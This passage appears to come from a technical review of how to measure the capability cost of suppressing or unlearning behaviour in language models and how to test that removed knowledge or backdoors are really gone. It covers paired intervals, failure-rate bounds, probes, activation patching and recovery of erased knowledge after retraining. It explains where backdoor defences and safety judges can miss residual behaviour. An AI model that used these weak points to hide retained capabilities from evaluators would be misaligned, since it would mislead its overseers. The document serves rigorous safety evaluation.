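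Su and colleagues used gradient ascent to make Llama-3.1-8B forget sets of fifty Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points on questions about those passages, 3.6 points on other passages about the same subject and 2.9 points on unrelated subjects. The loss on unrelated subjects is almost certainly collateral damage, but some of the 3.6-point loss might not be, because a model retrained without the fifty passages might also know a little less about their subject. The retrained model is therefore the better baseline for judging the method, though the original model is the right one for deciding whether to deploy, since users experience the whole loss.

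### Testing a small drop against the budget

Suppose a model answers 1,500 questions before and after suppression. Sixty answers (4%) change from right to wrong and thirty (2%) from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 2 points. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the standard error of such a change as

√[(b + c) − (b − c)²/n] / n

where b is the number of newly wrong answers, c the number of newly right ones and n the number of questions. Here it is √(90 − 0.6)/1,500, or 0.63 points. The 95% interval is 2 ± 1.96 × 0.63, which is about 0.8 to 3.2 points.

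The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a true loss above 3 points remains plausible. If the capability budget ε is 3 points, this test does not show that the model stays within it. Since only losses count against the budget, the developer could use a one-sided 95% limit, but that limit is 3.04 points, still slightly over budget.

This paired calculation compares the two models question by question. Most of the uncertainty in an accuracy score comes from which questions are in the test, and that largely cancels when both models answer the same ones. If accuracy fell from 70% to 68% and the developer treated the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval for the drop would run from −1.3 to 5.3 points, which includes zero and so would not show that accuracy had fallen. In *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*,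 paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, warns against the common mistake of treating "no significant difference" as proof that nothing was lost. If four of 100 answers become wrong and two become right, accuracy drops by 2 points, but the interval for the drop runs from −2.8 to 6.8. The difference is not significant, yet the model may have lost almost 7 points. A claim of no important loss needs a margin chosen in advance and an interval that stays within it.

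Singh also gives a formula for planning the number of questions:

n = 6.18 × d / m²

Here d is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, and m is the margin. The formula assumes that there is no true loss. If the true loss is 2 points and the budget is 3, only 1 point is left as a margin. With d at 6%, the test then needs about 3,700 questions for an 80% chance of passing. (Singh presents the formula for a test that limits both losses and gains. For that test the chance of passing is nearer 60%, but for a one-sided budget 80% is correct.)

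The value of d depends on the benchmark. When compressed models were compared with their originals, it was typically 14% on MMLU but only 4.8% on GPQA, a set of harder science questions. A margin of 2 points therefore requires 2,164 questions on MMLU but 749 on GPQA.

The newly wrong and newly right answers are worth reporting alongside the net change in accuracy. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, Singh found that the typical share of changed results was about five times the typical net change. In 145 comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

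A confidence interval computed over test questions does not account for differences between training runs. Xu and colleagues applied one published defence to the same backdoored language model three times, each time with a different random sample of clean training examples. The defence removed the backdoor every time, but task accuracy rose by 0.45 points in the first run, fell by 8.60 in the second and rose by 0.70 in the third. Even simple intervals are uncommon. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

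### Faults of combined scores

Many papers reduce suppression and accuracy to one number. For backdoors, a common choice is the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = ½ × [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1]

A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 1% is rated 0.97 whether accuracy stays the same or rises by 3 points, because the formula replaces a negative fall in accuracy with zero. An unexpected gain is a useful sign that the starting model was undertrained, but the rating does not show it. Among BackdoorBench's published results for five defences, Xu and colleagues found that this replacement affected 13 of 15 results for the three attacks with undertrained models and none of the 25 for properly trained models. Keeping the negative value would not correct the baseline, but it would let readers see that there was a problem.

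The rating also gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success. A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 1% and loses 20 points of accuracy gets 0.87. One that cuts it only to 20% and loses no accuracy gets 0.875, though few developers would consider the two equally good.

Measuring suppression alone is worse still, because a ruined model can get a perfect score. A classifier that guesses at random among ten classes no longer responds to the trigger. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, an early version of ANP left some models with 10% accuracy, and their test counted these as successful removals. They then required image classifiers to stay within 20 points of their accuracy before the defence, and language models to score at least 10 points above chance on MMLU. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports the same problem in unlearning, where higher learning rates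 generally lowered accuracy on the forget set while destroying the model's usefulness. Minimums like those Xu and colleagues set exclude only ruined models, so the capability budget still has to be much stricter.

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) corrects accuracy on four-option questions for guessing, using (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75 with negative values set to zero, and multiplies the result by a forgetting score. A model that answers at or below chance therefore gets zero, however much it has forgotten. But the combined score doesn't distinguish a model with 0.9 for forgetting and 0.4 for corrected accuracy from one with 0.6 for both, since each gets 0.36. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability and safety separately, which avoids this problem.

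### What a report of costs should state

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none used a numerical margin set in advance. The list below adapts Singh's proposed reporting standard to suppression and adds the points above.

1. The baseline. Give the original model's accuracy and, where possible, the accuracy of a twin before and after the same procedure. For unlearning, include a retrained model if one exists.
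2. The capability budget and the minimum acceptable accuracy, with confirmation that the developer set both before testing.
3. The procedure, including the suppression strength, the length of training, the learning-rate schedule and the amount and source of clean or retained data.
4. For each benchmark, the number of questions, the newly wrong and newly right answers, the net change with its sign, and a paired interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates paired tests and intervals from per-question results.
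5. Whether the interval stays within the budget. If it doesn't, the report should say that the test has not shown the budget to be met, even if the average loss is smaller than the budget.
6. The number of training runs and the result of each, including failed ones.
7. Results on tasks that played no part in choosing the settings, some of which should require long written answers, and on close neighbours of the target behaviour. For refusal training, these include false refusals.
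8. The scoring rule, which must be the same before and after. In one test by Singh, changing how the software extracted final answers from identical outputs moved accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.
9. The remaining frequency of the target behaviour, as a separate figure.
10. Where to find the per-question results, so that others can repeat the calculation.

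## Checking that the behaviour is gone

Developers' claims about a suppressed behaviour vary widely in strength. The weakest is that the behaviour is rare on one stated kind of input. A stronger claim is that it is also rare on other kinds, and the strongest is that the model no longer has the knowledge behind the behaviour.

### Rarity on a stated distribution

Suppose a developer draws 300 questions at random from last month's use, adds a wrong suggestion to each, and the model resists every one. If the true failure rate on such prompts is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A rate of 2% would produce this result only 0.2% of the time, but a rate of 0.5% would produce it 22% of the time. The usual 95% limit is the rate at which the probability falls to 5%:

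(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can claim a failure rate of at most about 1%. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about three million such trials. The trials also have to be independent. Ten responses to each of 30 questions don't count as 300 trials, because responses to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

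The rule assumes that the judge, meaning the person or model that marks the responses, never misses a failure. If the judge misses a fifth of them, only 0.8p of the trials lead to a recorded failure, so the limit of 3/n applies to 0.8p:

p ≈ 3/(0.8n) = 3.75/n

If the judge catches 80% of failures, 300 clean trials support an upper limit of 1.25% on the failure rate, and a limit of 1% takes 375 clean trials. The catch rate is usually an estimate too. If the judge caught 40 of 50 known failures, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 66%, and allowing for uncertainty in both the catch rate and the failure rate raises the limit to about 1.8%. The known failures should also resemble those the suppressed model might still produce, which may be subtler than the original behaviour.

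If the model fails at least once, the developer can use a Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the failure rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have a probability of only 2.5%. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the equation for x failures in n trials:

Σ (n choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2, summed over k from 0 to x

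For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. The lower end comes from the matching equation for counts of x or more. Three failures in 300 trials give an interval from 0.2% to 2.9%. With no failures, the upper end is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, because only half of the 5% is used for the upper end. A developer who needs only an upper limit can replace α/2 with α. Supporting a limit of 1% then takes about 475 trials if one of them fails.

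The developer has to set the number of trials in advance, because a developer who kept testing until the interval looked good enough would certify too many bad models. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses intervals that stay valid no matter when testing stops, although its tool is for ordinary software.

### What certification frameworks add

A limit on how often a behaviour occurs is clear only to the extent that the inputs it covers are clearly described. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for describing them. A Lumos program stores possible scenarios as a graph, draws random parts of it and turns them into prompts. It can then apply standard statistics such as the Clopper–Pearson interval. The main benefit is that others can read, rerun and change the exact distribution of inputs.

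Chaudhary and colleagues found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen3 4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The image model Qwen-VL gave incorrect and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time for right turns in the rain. It takes far fewer tests to show that a model often fails than to show that it rarely does. For instance, 29 failures in 29 trials are enough to support a lower limit of 90% on the failure rate.

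It is harder to set a useful lower limit on a failure rate when the rate is low. Nazeri and colleagues sampled responses to one prompt and, at one setting of the model's randomness, found no harmful ones, so the lower limit was zero. Their own method searches for harmful responses and adds up their probabilities, calculated exactly from the model's probability for each token. If the search finds two different harmful responses with probabilities of two and one in a million, the rate for that prompt is at least three in a million. This limit has no sampling error, but the judge must be right about both responses. The method could disprove a claim that the rate is below one in a million without millions of samples, but it can't prove such a claim, because the search may miss harmful responses.

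These limits apply to single attempts, and a determined user can make many. At a failure rate of 1%, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem for agents that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task. In one example, the developer wants to show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones.

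The number of attempts this record covers depends on what happens after a failure. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, so that it needs four successes in a row, the record covers 169 attempts at individual milestones, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress and needs only four successes in total, the record covers only ten attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's chance of success in deployment never exceeds its chance in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this, and having the same average success rate isn't enough. Suppose one user in a hundred knows a trick that always works, and everyone else always fails. Each of two steps then succeeds 1% of the time on average, and multiplying these rates gives a 0.01% chance of completing both. But the user with the trick always completes both, so the true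 figure is 1%.

### Reach: wordings, languages, turns and indirect questions

The failure rate on a mixture of inputs is an average over its groups:

overall rate = Σ (share of group g) × (failure rate in group g)

A group with a share of zero adds nothing to this sum, so the model could fail on every prompt in that group without changing the test result. A limit for one distribution therefore implies nothing about another. Even a group that makes up 0.1% of the test distribution has a 74% chance of not appearing among 300 prompts.

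A limit on the failure rate in testing also gives a limit for deployment if the developer knows how far the two prompt distributions differ. If no prompt is more than ten times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most ten times the rate in the test. This is little help against attackers, who can choose prompts that the test almost never includes.

Choosing the groups in advance and sampling each one separately is therefore better. Sixty trials without the behaviour in a group support an upper limit of 5% on its rate in that group. With twenty groups, at least one of the 95% limits is likely to be wrong. For all twenty to hold with 95% confidence, each limit has to be ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6/n, where n is the number of clean trials in the group.

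New wordings are the easiest group to add, and they can change the result completely. In one of their tests, Peleg and colleagues found that NPO seemed to work until they went beyond direct questions. Indirect questions, which leave out the name of the topic, should be a separate group.

A multi-turn conversation should count as one trial, which fails if the model fails at any turn. A test that stops after the first answer would miss the unlearned answers that Pan and Wang recovered by asking models to reconsider. Lumos can sample multi-turn conversations with a method that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 for testing catastrophic risks. The method links related harmful questions in a graph, and each random path through the graph becomes a conversation.

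Tests in other languages need a control. If a model can't answer ordinary questions in Welsh, its failure to reveal a fact in Welsh is poor evidence of suppression. The developer should also translate ordinary questions of similar difficulty and check that the model still answers them.

Models that accept images need further tests, because a photograph may elicit a fact that a typed name does not. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) includes tests with reworded prompts, altered images, and questions that cross between images and text.

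Searching for prompts that make the model fail is a good way to discover kinds of prompt that the developer overlooked. As Ray and Thakkar point out, a counterexample proves that failure is possible, but a search doesn't give a failure rate, whether or not it finds one. Once a search has found a new kind of prompt that causes failures, the developer can estimate the failure rate for that kind by sampling more prompts like it.

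### Whether removed knowledge is absent or only unexpressed

A model that never reveals a fact may still contain it. Three kinds of test look for such residual knowledge:

- Brief retraining tests how easily the knowledge returns.
- Rounding replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values, as developers often do to save memory. It tests whether the forgetting depends on small changes to the weights. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, an original weight of 0.52 and an edited weight of 0.54 both become 0.5, so the edit disappears.
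- Reading out activations tests whether the information is still present inside the network while it processes a question. This often involves a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations.

Each test needs a reference model that never learned the material, because the results can be misleading without one. Retraining adds new knowledge as well as restoring old knowledge, so it would improve any model somewhat. Rounding a model's weights can make all of its answers worse, which may look like forgetting. A probe may succeed by picking up differences between the test texts that are unrelated to what the model learned.

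Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone various unlearning methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge. They also measured how much unlearning had changed the model internally. For each weight, they squared the gradient of the loss on a text, averaged the result over many texts, and compared the averages before and after unlearning. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy on hazardous questions rose after retraining, on a scale from 0 to 1.

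| Unlearning method | Internal change on hazardous text | Internal change on Wikipedia text | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | about 0 |
| RMU | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.27 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.4% | 0.5% | 0.30 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.01 or less |

The large change on Wikipedia text shows that the models in the last row had collapsed, so their apparent resistance to retraining is misleading. An ordinary capability test would also have revealed the collapse, because their accuracy on general questions had dropped sharply. The methods in the first row had hardly changed the model, so retraining had nothing to restore.

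That first row is also a partial control, because retraining added almost nothing to models that still had their knowledge. Retraining therefore probably taught few new facts, and most of the gains for RMU and Adaptive-RMU must be recovered knowledge. The paper's percentages imply that the two methods had removed roughly 0.27 and 0.30, so retraining restored nearly all of it. A model that had never learned the material would be a better control.

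Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, report an even faster return. They trained a small network to recite a secret and then edited the part responsible. When they retrained the network on the secret, the recitation came back after one training step, but the unedited network took two steps by the same count, so the exact number means little. A probe also detected the secret with perfect accuracy throughout. Because the network held only one secret, the probe could succeed just by recognising the text.

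A second experiment, with nine secrets, is more convincing because Rupa and Andy tested the probe on secrets it had not trained on. They also had a reference network that had never memorised any of the secrets. They trained the network that had memorised them to imitate the reference, which cut the probability of reciting a secret from 0.98 to 0.00003. The probe's best accuracy after this training was still 0.92, compared with 0.66 on the reference network. Without the reference, a developer might have compared 0.92 with the 0.5 expected from guessing and overestimated what remained.

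This probe detects whether a text was memorised but does not reveal its content. In another model, Rupa and Andy removed the direction that the probe relied on, and the model still recited the text. A trace that a probe can detect may therefore not help anyone recover the text. Similarly, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) found that simple probes could still identify which texts were in the forget set after unlearning, but identifying those texts is easier than recovering the facts in them.

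Probe results can also overstate removal. After one of Rupa and Andy's own interventions, a probe's accuracy fell to zero, but a two-way classifier that is always wrong still separates the two classes perfectly, and swapping its labels would make it always right. They recommend reporting the accuracy or one minus the accuracy, whichever is larger.

Multiple-choice tests are also a weak check of the activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) notes that a model can fail every multiple-choice question just because of a disrupted ranking of a few options. The study instead trains a decoder at each layer to write out the forgotten answer.

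It is less clear whether unrelated training brings knowledge back. Rupa and Andy's edited network did not recover its secret during fifty steps of training on other text. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), however, erased knowledge returned after training on non-target data, as the network tended to restore its original encoding. That study did not test larger models. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model should therefore also test it after ordinary fine-tuning.

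### A score based on activation patching

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, propose a test that needs no probe. It uses the original model, the unlearned model and a reference trained without the forget set:

1. Give the original model a question and its correct answer, and record the log probability of the answer.
2. At one layer, replace the activations that predict the answer with those of the reference. Record how far the log probability falls.
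3. Repeat the second step with the activations of the unlearned model.
4. Divide the second fall by the first, and limit the result to between 0 and 1.

If the unlearned model's activations still carry the fact, the original model can use them to predict the answer, and the ratio stays near 0. At one layer in the example, the reference's activations lowered the log probability by 1.30 and the unlearned model's lowered it by 0.30, for a ratio of 0.23. The final score averages these ratios, giving more weight to layers where the reference's activations lowered the log probability more.

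Lee and colleagues used 60 models, half of them trained on the forget set, to test whether the score detects knowledge. The score ranked a model without the knowledge above one with it 97.1% of the time. They then used 150 unlearned models, produced by eight methods, to test its stability, counting only models that had kept at least 80% of their usefulness and appeared to have forgotten. On a scale where 1 is best, stability was 0.97 after rounding the weights to four bits and 0.90 after one pass of retraining. Overall, the score did better than 19 other measures.

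Lee and colleagues suggest that developers could skip the repeated tests after rounding and retraining, but that seems premature. A stable score doesn't show that the model's answers stay forgotten, and they also observe that one pass of retraining can restore those answers. In addition, all 150 of their models were small Llama models that had learned about the invented authors in TOFU.

The score is most useful for finding differences between question types that an average would hide. One model, which had learned to reply "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, including names and titles. These low scores mean that the model still had almost all of the knowledge.

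Without a reference model, a developer can run the third step alone. This ranked the 150 models in almost the same order as the full procedure (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it gives no threshold for deciding that the knowledge is absent. A developer can therefore use it to choose between methods, but not to claim that the knowledge has been removed.

### A method that held up better

The λ sweep on celebrity facts linked reversibility to suppression strength, but resistance to retraining also depends on the method. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) argue in *RepSelect* that most unlearning methods change the model mainly along directions that ordinary text also uses. Such changes damage other abilities, and retraining easily reverses them because it works along the same directions. RepSelect weakens these common directions in each update, which leaves changes that are more specific to the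 unwanted material.

Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five other methods at equal disruption, stopping each method once the KL divergence from the original model on Wikipedia text exceeded 0.01. They then retrained the models and measured how far the probability of the unwanted answers remained below its original level. In all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets, this remaining reduction was 4 to 40 times larger with RepSelect than with the best competing method. With Llama on hazardous biology, the answer probability was 0.017 after unlearning and at most 0.033 after retraining.

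The ratios are so large partly because some competitors barely reduced the probability of the answers within such a tight limit on disruption. On text about animal abuse, RepSelect itself reduced the probability by only 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, leaving a fifty-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰). But that figure is for one exact answer, and the model could write a different abusive one.

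These tests used knowledge and habits that the models had acquired in their original training, so there was no reference model without them to compare against. The results are good evidence that the suppressed behaviour is hard to recover, but they can't establish that it is gone. With invented facts, researchers can easily train a reference model that has never seen them, but the conclusions may not transfer to knowledge acquired in original training. When Rupa and Andy added a secret to a model by fine-tuning, a probe trained on naturally memorised texts could not detect it.

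### What mathematical proof could add

A proof can cover every input in a set, including those nobody thought to sample. Ray and Thakkar give the example of a safety monitor whose input is a number. The number is below 50 in 99.43% of cases, and an automatic solver proves that the monitor handles all of these correctly. Only the other 0.57% need sampling. By the 3/n rule, 300 trials there without a failure would limit the overall failure rate to about 0.006%. Sampling alone would need more than 50,000 trials to establish the same limit.

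The tool requires a deterministic program, a finite set of whole-number inputs, a known input distribution and a yes-or-no property that a program can check. A language model's randomness is a minor obstacle, because the random seed can count as another input. The property is a bigger one, because nobody has a formal definition of sycophancy or harm. If a second model judged the outputs, the proof would cover only that model's verdicts.

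The other obstacle is size. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token responses to a single prompt. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, existing methods that analyse a network's weights don't scale to modern language models and become too imprecise. These methods also need access to the weights, which many companies keep private.

Proof can already help with narrow properties. Chaudhary and colleagues tested for private email information with a verifier that covers the whole distribution of responses to each prompt, so they only had to sample prompts. This is possible because a program can recognise an email address, which is much easier than recognising bad advice.

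### Which test each claim needs

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is rarer than a stated rate on one kind of input | A fixed number of independent random trials, with an upper limit corrected for failures the judge misses |
| The behaviour is more frequent than a stated rate | A lower confidence limit or, for a single prompt, the summed probabilities of known bad responses |
| Many attempts are unlikely to succeed | Trials of whole series of attempts, or tests of each step with stated assumptions about what a failure erases |
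| The behaviour stays rare in new wordings, languages, longer conversations and indirect questions | A separate sample and limit for each group, corrected for the number of groups, with ordinary questions in the same form as a control |
| Removed knowledge does not return easily | Brief retraining and rounding, compared with a model that never learned it, plus a test of general accuracy |
| Removed knowledge is absent | The retraining and rounding tests, together with activation patching or probes on unseen facts, all compared with a model that never learned it |
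| The behaviour cannot occur on any input in a set | A mathematical proof, which is currently feasible only for narrow properties that a program can check |
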